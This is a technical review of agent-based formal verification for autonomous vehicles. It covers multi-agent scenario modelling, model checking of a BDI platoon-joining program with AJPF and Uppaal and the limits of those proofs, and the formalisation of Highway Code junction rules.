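# Agent-based verification of autonomous vehicle behaviour: methods, scope and limits

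## What agent-based verification is

Agent-based verification is a group of methods for checking how an autonomous vehicle behaves among other road users. These methods treat each vehicle and each person in a scene as an agent, a separate decision-maker that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The vehicle being checked is called the ego vehicle. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) defines verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements.

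An ego vehicle is turning left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no green arrow, in a country that drives on the right. A car is coming the other way, and a pedestrian on the street that the ego vehicle is about to enter is walking towards the kerb. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a taxonomy of 21 driving behaviours, ranks this "unprotected" left turn as having the highest safety load, because the vehicle has to deal with the gap in oncoming traffic, people on the crossing and right of way at once.

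Suppose an engineer checks the ego vehicle alone, with the oncoming car on a fixed course at a fixed speed. This check shows whether the gap is long enough for that car at that speed. But the oncoming driver may slow down on seeing the ego vehicle edge forward. The pedestrian may then take the slowing car as a signal to cross. The ego vehicle, halfway through its turn, has to stop for the pedestrian in the path of the oncoming driver, who expected it to be gone. The fixed-course check includes none of these reactions, though each is reasonable given what came just before it.

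There is some evidence that people react to automated cars in this way. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025), a comparison of automated and human-driven vehicles at urban left turns, found that pedestrians slowed near the automated ones even though these moved smoothly. The suggested reason is that the automated cars gave unclear signs of yielding, whereas human drivers braked harder, which may have been more reassuring. That explanation is a guess, but the slowing itself shows that pedestrians respond to how the car drives.

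Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a crash on June 3, 2022, in which one of the company's driverless robotaxis was turning left as another car approached at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane meant for buses and right turns. The robotaxi's software predicted that the other car would turn right, into the robotaxi's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight on and hit the rear right side of the stopped robotaxi. Police put most of the fault on the other driver. Braking was the right response to the predicted turn but a bad one to what the other car did, so a test of the braking function by itself would probably have revealed no problem.

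### What the model has to contain

A multi-agent model must specify how each agent moves, how it decides, what it can sense or be told, and what the road permits. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), which describes a verification tool of the same name, defines all four precisely, so its definitions are a convenient guide.

Motion is a function that takes an agent's position, speed, heading, current mode (such as waiting or turning) and a length of time, and returns where the agent ends up. Decisions are conditional rules for switching modes, such as "start turning if the oncoming car is more than 60 metres away". The tool compiles the whole scene into a hybrid automaton, which is a state machine whose modes each contain continuous motion.

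The ego vehicle makes decisions using sensor readings, which may differ from the true state of the scene. If it measures the oncoming car's position to within half a metre, the model includes every reading that the error could produce, and the turn can begin if any of them satisfies the condition. Other models also include messages between vehicles, such as lorries travelling in a convoy. Finally, a map lists which mode changes are available from each lane, so a car cannot move into a lane that does not exist.

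These ingredients and a starting arrangement of road users produce a scenario, which consists of a road layout, the starting arrangement, and how the situation develops from it.

The decisions of the other road users are the hardest of the four to get right. The modeller may have the oncoming car hold its speed, or let it do anything within physical limits. A contract is a middle option that binds each vehicle to certain behaviour, provided the others keep to stated limits. The modeller can also treat the turn as a game. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) reviews models in which the turning driver either turns or waits, the oncoming driver either keeps going or slows, and each chooses based on what the other is likely to do. Some of these models have the drivers move at the same time. Others have one move first, which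 assumes that the second driver sees the first one's move before choosing.

The choice of tool also limits what a model can express. In the formalism of Li and colleagues, agents affect one another only when one of them changes mode. The formalism cannot directly represent an oncoming driver who slows in proportion to how far the ego vehicle has crept forward, so the modeller has to break that behaviour into steps.

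### Kinds of property

A property is a statement about the model's behaviour that is precise enough for a check to determine whether it is true. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as the ego vehicle touching the oncoming car or the pedestrian. A liveness property states that something required eventually happens, such as the ego vehicle clearing the junction.

Verification has to check that the car makes progress as well as that it stays safe, because a car that never moves satisfies the safety property. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) simulates left turns in which oncoming cars might or might not yield. One of the planning methods it compares ended in deadlock, and another waited needlessly. The paper's proposed method had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs. Twenty runs are too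 few to rank planners with much confidence, but they show that a planner can avoid a crash without completing the turn.

Timing properties specify deadlines and delays, such as requiring the ego vehicle to leave the oncoming lane within four seconds of entering it. The usual model for checking them is a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. Probabilistic properties limit the probability of an event instead of ruling it out, for example by requiring the chance of a collision during the turn to be below one in a million.

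Obeying traffic rules is different from avoiding collisions. For example, the ego vehicle must give way to a pedestrian on a crossing even when it could pass in front without hitting anyone. To check compliance with a rule, someone must first express it in logic. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) writes rules as timed automata, then converts them into plans for a BDI agent, which is programmed with explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it is carrying out). One such plan has the condition "pedestrian-ahead".

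A belief here is only an entry in the program's memory, and it may be false. That matters a good deal for what a property covers. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set two safety properties side by side. Written in temporal logic, where $\Box$ means "at all future moments" and $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes", they are

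$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}.$$

The formula on the left is about the world, and the one on the right is about the program. An engineer can check the second without modelling the street, but it would hold even if the ego vehicle hit a pedestrian its cameras had missed. Liveness properties can also be about either the world or the program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal, which a car with a faulty positioning system could satisfy in the wrong street. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present their guarantees as guarantees about decisions.

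Even a simple requirement spans several levels. Leahy and colleagues point out that to follow the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", the vehicle must perceive the pedestrian, decide to stop and then carry out the stop. Each step needs its own kind of description, and combining results across the steps is much harder than getting a result for any one of them.

### Why the combinations multiply

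Every agent added to a scene multiplies the number of possible situations. If each vehicle can be in one of three modes, $N$ vehicles have $3^N$ joint modes: 81 for four vehicles and 59,049 for ten. Within each joint mode, the vehicles' positions and speeds also vary continuously.

Maps further increase the number of mode combinations. Li and colleagues modelled just two cars changing lanes on a three-lane road and wrote out every combination of their modes in advance, as many older tools require. The resulting automaton had 11,025 modes and 122,580 transitions.

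Most combinations never occur, however, and a method can avoid generating them. In another of their examples, vehicles drive in a line, each one cruising, braking or stopped, and the leader brakes at the start. The braking passes down the line, so the last vehicle can never have stopped while the first is still cruising. Their analysis generated combinations only as it reached them, and for four vehicles it visited 11 of the 81. For the two lane-changing cars it visited 5. How much this helps depends on the scene. A line of cars behind a single braking leader is unusually orderly, and a junction where several drivers and pedestrians may each go first would leave many more combinations possible.

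### What a positive result means

A proof covers every run of a model, from every starting state the model allows. Model checking achieves this coverage by automatically searching every reachable state for a violation of the stated property. *D4+* (2025) describes the outcome as either a certificate of correctness or a counterexample, meaning a specific run that breaks the property. Program model checking runs the same kind of search on the program that will drive the vehicle, which removes the risk that the model and the program differ.

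Continuous motion has infinitely many states, so tools work with sets of states. The reachable set contains all the states that the modelled vehicles could be in at a given time, and the scene is safe if that set never overlaps the set of collision states. Computing the reachable set exactly is usually impractical, so tools compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. A proof that the larger set is safe also holds for the exact model, but an overlap with the collision states may be a false alarm.

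A passed test shows only that the vehicle met the requirement in the runs that someone tried. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware in simulation. It collided in 7 of 273 unprotected-left-turn runs and in none of 150 runs with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The seven collisions establish that Autoware can fail at left turns, but it may also fail at the crosswalk in runs that nobody tried. Some researchers add test agents to the simulation, which are simulated road users given the goal of creating a situation worth testing. A pass is more informative with these agents, but it still applies only to the runs tested.

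The testers deliberately drew more cases from high-risk conditions, so 7 in 273 is not an accident rate either, and left turns in ordinary traffic should go wrong less often. To get a rate, Liu and colleagues ran a separate experiment with traffic agents, which are simulated road users meant to behave as ordinary traffic around the ego vehicle. After correcting for the dangerous manoeuvres they had added, they estimated about 3 crashes per thousand miles. A statistical estimate like this has a margin of error and applies to traffic that resembles the traffic used to produce it.

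Real driving also gives estimates, but they are imprecise for rare events. Cruise reported one incident like that of June 2022 in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. If the turns were independent and equally risky, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from roughly 0.2 to 45 incidents per million turns.

Simulation is used for more than one purpose. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. An algorithm that is good at finding crashes may not be useful for estimating how common they are.

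### Verification, validation and assurance

All these results concern stated requirements, and usually a model. Validation checks whether the requirements and the model are the right ones. For example, a proof might show that the ego vehicle's left turn is safe as long as oncoming drivers keep to the speed limit and obey lane markings. The oncoming driver in the 2022 crash did neither, so the crash would happen even though the proof was sound, because the model's assumptions about drivers were wrong. Requirements can also be wrong. For instance, "never touch a pedestrian" permits a car to pass close enough to make one jump back onto the kerb.

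The meanings of "verification" and "validation" vary between fields. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses "validation" for the whole range of methods from failure search to reachability, much of which other researchers call verification.

Assurance is broader than either. It means establishing whether there is good reason to trust the complete system, including its sensors, brakes, maintenance and operators, within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and traffic conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. This is usually done with a safety case, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a specific context. A proof about a left turn can be one piece of that evidence.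 Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on June 24, 2026, are built around a safety case.

### Origins

The testing side of the field borrows from chip design, where verification can take up to 70% of the design effort. Chip engineers surround a design with a testbench, a program that feeds it inputs, checks its responses and records coverage, meaning how much of the design's behaviour the tests have exercised. In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) applied this method to cars, treating the ego vehicle as the design and simulated pedestrians as part of the testbench. They used agents because, unlike most chips,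 a car keeps reacting, so a fixed list of inputs soon stops fitting the situation.

BDI agents come from artificial intelligence research in the 1980s. Chance and colleagues credit Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky with a key part in developing both BDI programming and early multi-agent systems. Programming languages for BDI agents followed, including Jason and Gwendolen. Model checking developed separately in computer science. Researchers later combined the two by extending Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, to check what an agent believes and intends. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) applied the extended checker to the agent program that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves a convoy.

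## Proving that a driving agent decides correctly

The convoy program is a good example because its proof covers the code that drives the vehicle, whereas most proofs cover only a model. Maryam Kamali, Louise Dennis, Owen McAree, Michael Fisher and Sandor Veres published *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* in February 2016 and knew of no earlier verification of this kind. The tools have improved in the ten years since, though less than one might expect.

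A platoon here is a line of vehicles on a motorway behind a lead vehicle with a professional driver. The followers automatically steer and stay about 5 metres apart. Every vehicle runs a program that exchanges messages with the others, and the lead vehicle's program handles requests to join and leave.

### How a car joins

Suppose a car wants to slot in ahead of a lorry that is already in the platoon.

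1. The car sends the leader a request with the position it wants.
2. If the platoon is below its maximum length, the leader tells the lorry to open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. Once the leader learns that the gap is there, it sends the car its agreement.
4. The car's driver changes lane by hand.
5. The car's automatic speed control comes on and brings it closer to the vehicle ahead.
6. At less than 20 metres the automatic steering comes on too, and the car tells the leader that it is in place.
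7. The leader tells the lorry to close up to about 5 metres again, then confirms to the car that it has joined.

Leaving is similar. The vehicle asks, waits for permission, drops back, hands speed and steering to the driver and changes lane.

Safety here depends mostly on the order of the steps. A car that changed lanes before step 3 would be moving into a gap about its own length. So the main requirement is that the decision program never starts the lane change without the leader's agreement. The speed control must also wait until the car is in the correct lane, and the steering control must wait until the car is close enough to the vehicle ahead.

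### The decision program

Each vehicle's software has three layers. Feedback controllers written in MATLAB adjust speed and steering continuously. A BDI agent decides what to do next. Between them, an abstraction layer turns streams of sensor readings into plain facts, such as "close enough to join", and turns the agent's instructions into commands for the controllers.

The agent therefore receives only the fact that the car has come within the joining distance, never a figure like 18.6 metres. Dennis explains in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that this makes an exhaustive search possible, because an agent that reacts to yes-or-no facts has a finite number of situations to handle, even though positions and speeds can take infinitely many values.

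The agent is written in Gwendolen, a language that Dennis and Farwer introduced in *Gwendolen*. They developed it partly to test how well a Java toolkit for agent languages worked with the Java PathFinder model checker. A Gwendolen program consists largely of plans, each with a trigger, a guard (the conditions for using the plan) and a body (the things to do).

The goal of joining the platoon triggers the follower's plan for changing lane. The plan's guard requires that the agent believes the leader has agreed, does not yet believe it has changed lane, and has no unfinished goal of adjusting its spacing. If the guard is true, the agent sets speed and steering to manual, starts the lane change and waits until it believes the lane change is complete. The guard of another plan then becomes true, and that plan switches on the speed control. The agent keeps working through its plans until it believes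 it has finished the whole procedure, including the leader's confirmation.

Mistakes in such programs usually arise when several things are true at once. Dennis gives the example of a robot with one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is a path. If the programmer has given path-following the higher priority, the robot keeps going when it believes both are present, and checking all four combinations of beliefs reveals the mistake.

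### One property, and how the checker tests it

Kamali and colleagues state the main requirement in temporal logic, with a letter for each part of the agent's state. With the names shortened, one version is

$$\Box\,(\mathbf{G}_{f3}\,\text{join} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{B}_{f3}\,\text{agreement}) \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\neg\,\mathbf{D}_{f3}\,\text{change-lane}$$

Here $f3$ is one of the followers, $\mathbf{G}$ marks a goal, $\mathbf{B}$ marks a belief, and $\mathbf{D}$ marks an action that the agent performs. The formula means that if the vehicle has the goal of joining but never believes that it has the leader's agreement, it never starts the lane change.

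This formula should be enough here, although it doesn't require the belief to come before the lane change. A car that changed lane at once and received the agreement ten seconds later would satisfy it, because the car did come to believe that it had the agreement. But the check covers every pattern of incoming messages, including the one where the agreement never arrives. A car that moves too early would also change lane in that run, and so violate the formula. The paper also gives a stricter version, which forbids the lane change unless the belief comes first.

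The team verified similar properties for speed control, steering control and leaving the platoon. They also verified liveness properties. For instance, if the car asks to join, eventually receives the agreement and is not already in the right lane, it eventually starts the lane change.

The tool for all of these is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), the extended checker mentioned in the previous section. Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe how it works in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*. Gwendolen programs run on an interpreter written in Java, and AJPF runs that interpreter on a special virtual machine that can save its state and return to it. Wherever events could go more than one way, such as a message arriving or not, the machine follows one branch, then backs up and follows another. As it does this, AJPF builds a graph of numbered states and records which of the relevant beliefs, goals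 and actions hold in each. It then searches the graph for a path that violates the property.

The agent needs something to react to, so Kamali and colleagues replaced the rest of the world with two simple untimed automata, one for messages from other vehicles and one for the car's own responses to commands. If the real system always replies within three seconds, the untimed model replies eventually, after any delay. The model is therefore an over-approximation of the real system, so a proof that uses it also holds when timing is included.

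Checking the agent this way took about 12 hours.

### Why there are two proofs

Checking one agent in AJPF took twelve hours, so checking the whole platoon this way is not feasible. Java PathFinder, on which AJPF is built, is already slow, and the team estimated that AJPF is at least ten times slower. Every extra message or sensor fact multiplies the number of combinations to check. AJPF also does not model elapsed time, so it cannot show that a manoeuvre at motorway speed meets its deadlines.

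For the platoon as a whole, they therefore used Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata. Their model contains a leader and three followers. Each follower has one automaton for the vehicle, with a clock, and one for the agent, which omits the agent's beliefs and keeps only the messages and commands it sends and receives. Each property took less than 3 seconds to check. One property is that whenever a car has received the leader's agreement, the vehicle that had to make room has already done so. Another is that after a join, the leader eventually has the gap closed again, unless the new vehicle is last in the line.

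A theorem joins the two sets of results. Take two vehicles with controllers $V_1$ and $V_2$, agents $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a communication link $C$. A prime marks a simplified version: $V'$ and $C'$ have no clocks, and $A'$ has no beliefs. The symbol $\parallel$ means "running alongside" and $\models$ means "satisfies". Suppose that

$$V_1' \parallel A_1 \parallel C' \models \varphi_a, \qquad V_2' \parallel A_2 \parallel C' \models \varphi_a,$$

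$$V_1 \parallel A_1' \parallel C \parallel A_2' \parallel V_2 \models \varphi_t,$$

where $\varphi_a$ is the agent property and $\varphi_t$ the timing property. Then the full system has both:

$$V_1 \parallel A_1 \parallel C \parallel A_2 \parallel V_2 \models \varphi_a \wedge \varphi_t.$$

AJPF has shown that each agent behaves correctly in untimed surroundings, which allow everything the real surroundings can do, so each agent also behaves correctly in the real ones. Uppaal has shown that the timing is right with simplified agents. The team treats the real agents' computation as instantaneous, so these agents add no delays of their own and the timing is right with them too.

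The argument works only if each agent property is local, meaning that it concerns the beliefs, goals and actions of a single agent. For example, the requirement "the car believes it has the agreement only if the leader believes the lorry has made room" involves two agents' beliefs, so checking one agent alone could not establish whether it holds.

A requirement also cannot set a time limit on a belief, because AJPF has no clocks and the agents in Uppaal have no beliefs. It can combine "the manoeuvre finishes within 5 seconds" with "the car believes that the manoeuvre has started", since each part involves only time or only belief. The restriction excludes some requirements that would be useful for a platoon, such as that a car must notice within half a second that the leader has gone silent.

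### How long joining takes

According to the timing result, a car completes the joining procedure in 50 to 90 seconds and the leaving procedure in 30 to 50. This result depends on engineers' estimates of how long each action takes: 20 ± 5 seconds to change lane, 10 ± 5 to adjust the spacing and 10 ± 5 to close up on the vehicle ahead.

The stated times do not produce the published ranges. Joining involves a wait while the gap opens, a lane change, the approach, and another wait while the gap closes, which total 30 to 70 seconds. Leaving involves one spacing adjustment and one lane change, which total 20 to 40 seconds. Both published ranges match exactly if adjusting the spacing takes 20 ± 5 seconds, so the model probably used that value and the text contains an error. The error does not affect the theorem, but it shows how directly the result depends on the estimates, since the range is little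 more than their sum. Uppaal adds the assurance that no sequence of messages in the model pushes a completed join outside that range.

That assurance depends on another simplification, that the leader handles only one request at a time. If two cars ask at once, one has to wait for the other to finish. The 90-second limit presumably starts when the leader takes up the request, so it would not cover the wait. A busy motorway entrance is a likely place for two cars to ask at once.

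### Weak points in the argument

The most serious limitation is that the proof covers a platoon with no plan for delayed or lost communication. Vehicles that drive 5 metres apart and depend on messages need such a plan. The team wanted the program to hold the platoon in a safe state when messages arrived late, and to dissolve it if the connection did not recover. Adding these two procedures increased the number of states so much that AJPF could not verify any property, so the team left them out of the verified program.

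The simplified agents in Uppaal may not match the real ones. Kamali and colleagues built the Uppaal model by hand. To connect it to the code, they extracted formulas describing the model's behaviour and verified these on the Gwendolen program. This safeguard is sensible but covers only the behaviour that someone thought to write down. In a later account, Dennis mentions that the simplified agents omit many edge cases, such as receiving an agreement that the car never asked for. The theorem assumes that real and simplified agents have exactly the same timing, so strictly it holds only if those edge cases do not occur.

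The team did not verify the feedback controllers either. They tested them in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and on small outdoor rovers, and left the proofs to control engineers. Filling this gap would require proofs about vehicle motion, which a later section covers. Because a human changes lane, the main property only restricts when the software starts the manoeuvre, and it would still hold if the driver pulled across early.

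### Belief and fact

Dennis combines the two main results to show that a car never starts joining the platoon unless there is room. AJPF shows that a car never starts joining unless it believes it has the leader's agreement, and Uppaal shows that whenever a car receives an agreement, the platoon has already made room.

The theorem states only that both results hold of the same system. It does not show that a car that believes it has the agreement has actually received one. That conclusion also requires assuming that the belief appears only when the leader has sent the message, and that the belief is still up to date. A forged message or an ordinary bug would break this assumption. In the Uppaal model, a driver can take too long over the lane change, and the leader then gives up and has the gap closed. If the car's program kept the old agreement in memory after that, the car could start moving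 into the closed gap while still satisfying the AJPF property.

In the model, "there is room" is a flag that changes when a vehicle has finished adjusting its spacing. On a motorway, the lorry's distance sensor would have to be right for the flag to match the actual gap.

The same gap is clearer in the taxi agent that Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) wrote in Gwendolen for *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*. The agent drives around a grid with fixed obstacles, and when every way forward leads to a collision, it has to pick the least damaging one. Using AJPF, they proved that it always chooses an obstacle with a "low" damage rating if there is one, and otherwise a "moderate" one. But the simulated world supplies the ratings, so the proof shows that the agent ranks its options correctly, not that a real car could tell a hedge from a wall in the half second before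 impact.

Dennis describes a cruise-control agent that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. If the model checker AJPF assumes nothing about the world, it has to try all 16 combinations of these facts every time the car acts. One can reasonably assume that no driver brakes and accelerates at once, which removes four combinations, and that the driver only accelerates when it is safe. These two assumptions cut the check from 32 minutes 17 seconds and 4,906 states to 8 minutes 22 seconds and 1,677 states.

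Drivers sometimes accelerate when it isn't safe, so the same description of the assumptions is used to generate a monitor, which runs alongside the agent and warns when events violate them. To test this, the researchers removed the feature that let the software overrule a driver who accelerated dangerously. The weakened program still passed the check that relied on the assumptions but failed the one without them. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at will, the monitor detected the broken assumption.

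The monitor tests whether the proof still applies, which is better than assuming that it does. But it relies on the same facts that the agent receives. If a faulty sensor reports "safe" when the road is blocked, and nothing else looks unusual, the agent and the monitor will both be wrong.

### Making the check faster

Most of AJPF's running time goes into building the graph of states, because each new state may require running a lot of Java code. Dennis and colleagues therefore had AJPF build the graph once and export it to SPIN or PRISM, two established model checkers, which can then test many properties on it. PRISM can also handle probabilities, such as how often a sensor fails. They acknowledge that building the graph is as slow as before and that a single check may not get any faster. The export also does not replace the hand-built timed model, because it does not go to Uppaal.

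Another approach is to shrink the program before verifying it, by deleting the parts that cannot affect the property being checked. *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* improves a method for doing this. An earlier version of the method, by Bordini and colleagues, cut the verification time for one property by 61%. Savings of that size help, but they would still leave AJPF much slower than SPIN. In a 2012 comparison, SPIN took 65 seconds to verify a property that took AJPF 9 hours.

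Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, cite that comparison as a reason for starting again with a different language, vGOAL. They translate vGOAL programs automatically into input for fast model checkers and prove that the translation preserves each program's meaning. They tried this on three warehouse robots that carry workpieces between stations. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states and the whole process took under two minutes. With three deliveries each, the model had 45,743 states and the process took more than seven hours. About 94% of that time went into generating the model, so that step remains the bottleneck.

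They also offer a shortcut, which splits the large problem into eleven smaller ones and took about 25 minutes on the same case. Any error it finds is a real fault in the program, but it can miss faults, so it is good for debugging and cannot replace the full proof.

In 2025, Yang and Holvoet reported a flaw in their own system in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making*. The running program made its next decision as soon as any robot finished its action, while the checked model waited for all of them, so the proofs were about a slightly different system from the one in the warehouse. Suppose two robots are heading for the same spot, and robot 1 has priority if they request it at the same time. Robot 1 always gets it in the model, but in the warehouse the spot went to whichever robot arrived first.

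Yang and Holvoet fixed this by making the real robots wait for one another, and then split long journeys into short hops to keep the waits brief. The extra hops raised the number of states from 1,186 to 2,635 and the checking time from 41 to 219 seconds. Waiting is acceptable in a warehouse, but vehicles on a motorway could hardly put off their decisions until every neighbour has finished its manoeuvre. A platoon would therefore need a model as irregular as reality, which Yang and Holvoet rejected because it makes the number of states grow exponentially.

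The episode is a good argument for AJPF's slow method, which runs the real interpreter and so leaves less room for such a mismatch. But the result is then guaranteed only for that interpreter. Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani (2025), in *CAN-Verify*, point out that Gwendolen always picks the first plan whose guard is true, whereas the standard theory of BDI agents allows any such plan. A program that AJPF has verified could therefore behave differently on an interpreter that chooses plans in another way.

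### Making it easier to use

CAN-Verify is meant to make the method usable by programmers with no training in logic. It checks an agent from several sets of starting beliefs in one run, and it accepts properties written in English, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_work holds". These properties must follow fixed templates word for word, and the templates mostly cover whether the agent will come to believe something. More complex properties, such as the platoon's timing limits, still require an expert.

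Researchers have also looked for a more general way to combine proofs than a theorem made for one system. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each component of a robot a contract, much like those used for vehicles in traffic. AJPF checks that the agent meets its guarantees, and other tools can check the other components. Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover built this way, and notes that the contract guaranteed correct behaviour for any set of locations, but the AJPF proof covered only specific ones.

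AJPF is still in use. *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies it to a BDI agent that acts as a robot's safety function. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends combining Gwendolen and AJPF because this checks the code that will run, which is much the same reason Kamali and colleagues gave. Both papers concern robots rather than cars. The approach requires a vehicle whose decisions are made by a readable program of plans, but Dennis acknowledges that many developers prefer to have machine learning connect inputs directly to outputs.

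*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes the newest form of automation, which comes from outside this line of work. Language models write specifications for ordinary software, and a conventional model checker then tests them for all inputs up to a fixed bound. The paper does not apply this system to BDI programs. If it transferred, it might take over some of the work that the platoon team did by hand, such as writing properties and modelling the surroundings. Someone would still have to check that the generated properties are the ones the platoon needs.

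## Checking agents against traffic rules and uncertain outcomes

The platoon engineers designed their own joining procedure, so they could make every step exact. Traffic law is harder to check a program against, because lawmakers wrote it for people, who can fill in what it leaves out. This is becoming a practical problem in Great Britain. In June 2026 the UK government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles to authorise. *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports ten draft principles. The first is that the vehicles should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, the official book of British road rules. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

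### One junction rule as a formula

In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) modelled three of the Code's fourteen rules on road junctions. Rule 170 covers watching for other road users, giving way to pedestrians and waiting for a safe gap. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. Rule 172 requires them to give way to traffic on the main road at a give-way sign or broken white line.

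In the wording of rule 170 that the team used, a driver turning into a road should watch for pedestrians crossing it: "If they have started to cross they have priority, so give way." The driver must also not cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough to do so safely. The team expressed this as two formulas. With the names shortened, they are

$$\Box\,\big((\text{watch} \wedge \text{crossing}) \rightarrow \text{give way}\big)$$

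$$\Box\,\big((\text{watch} \wedge \neg\text{crossing} \wedge \text{gap}) \rightarrow ((\text{gap} \wedge \neg\text{crossing})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{enter})\big)$$

The upper formula means that whenever the car is watching and someone is crossing, the car gives way. The lower formula, where $\mathsf{U}$ stands for "until", means that if the car is watching, nobody is crossing and there is a gap, then the gap stays open and nobody starts to cross until the car enters.

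Neither formula quite captures the rule. Both apply only while the car is watching, so a car that never watches satisfies them. The lower formula also constrains the pedestrian, because the formula is false if someone steps out after the car has looked, even if the car waits. A better version would be $\Box(\text{enter} \rightarrow \text{gap} \wedge \neg\text{crossing})$. The formula for rule 172 has an "and" where it should have an "if", so read literally it requires the car to be entering the junction at every moment.

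These slips probably didn't affect the results, because the team separately wrote the properties it checked, and the important ones have the right form. But a model checker couldn't have caught the slips, because it takes the formula as given.

### The automaton, the plans and the checks

The team's Uppaal model has one timed automaton for the car, one for the junction, and smaller ones for signs, gaps and other road users. The car's automaton goes from "away from the junction" to "at the junction" and then to "watching". If the junction's automaton signals that the junction is busy, the car waits and tries again. If the junction is free, the car checks for a gap and enters once there is one.

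A clock restricts each stage. Watching must fall between 0 and 3 time units, waiting between 1 and 5, and the gap check between 2 and 4. The team added these numbers, which do not come from the Highway Code, because the rules only imply that a driver waits for a reasonable time, and a timed model needs a figure.

The program itself is a BDI agent written in Gwendolen. Without their grid coordinates, its central plans are:

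```
+for_road_users : { B road_user }    <- +busy_roadjunction, wait;
+for_road_users : { B no_road_user } <- +free_roadjunction, check_safe_gap;
+safe_gap       : { B no_road_user } <- enter;
```

The trigger stands before the colon, the guard is in braces, and the actions follow the arrow. With the last plan, an agent that learns of a safe gap enters the junction if it believes that no road user is in the way. The matching property, in the notation of the platoon proof, is

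$$\Box\,\big(\mathbf{D}\,\text{enter} \rightarrow (\mathbf{B}\,\text{safe gap} \vee \mathbf{B}\,\text{new safe gap}) \wedge \mathbf{B}\,\text{no road user}\big)$$

where a "new" gap is one that opens after a wait. AJPF took 8 seconds to confirm it.

AJPF verified 12 properties, taking 6 to 10 seconds for each. Uppaal verified 18 properties of the automata, taking a hundredth of a second or less for each. According to the Uppaal results, the model never deadlocks, a car that is allowed to enter eventually does, and the car never enters while one, two or three other road users are crossing.

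Verifying some of the 30 properties shows little about the car's behaviour. One Uppaal property states that while the car is watching, at least one of three road users is either crossing or away from the junction, but those seem to be the only two things a road user in the model can do. Two of the AJPF properties begin "if the car believes it has stopped" with no "always" in front, so they apply only when the program starts. The car has not stopped anywhere by then, so they hold whatever it does later.

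The study is also narrow in scope. It models one agent on a small grid, without speed or trajectory, and the simulated environment supplies a yes-or-no value for whether a gap is safe. Alves and colleagues ran the two checks independently, so no theorem connects the results, whereas the platoon work has one.

The rule has since changed. Under the revised Code, drivers should also give way to people waiting to cross (UK government, *The Highway Code: 8 changes you need to know from 29 January 2022*). The 2021 proofs are still valid, but only for the old rule. Updating them would require adding a "waiting" state and deciding how a car distinguishes a pedestrian who wants to cross from one standing at the kerb for another reason.

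### What counts as a safe gap

Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, replace the yes-or-no gap with a description of the road. Their logic describes what lies along the car's path, piece by piece. For a car $E$, $re(E)$ is the space that it occupies, $free$ is empty road, $cs$ is any part of the junction, $\ell$ is the length of a piece, and $\frown$ means "followed by". A safe gap, and a safe gap on the junction ahead, are then

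$$sg(E) \equiv free \wedge \ell \geq size_E$$

$$sg_I(E) \equiv \langle (re(E) \wedge \neg cs) \frown (free \wedge \neg cs) \frown (sg(E) \wedge cs) \rangle$$

The longer formula is true if, somewhere in view, there is the car on its lane, then a stretch of empty lane, then an empty stretch of junction at least as long as the car.

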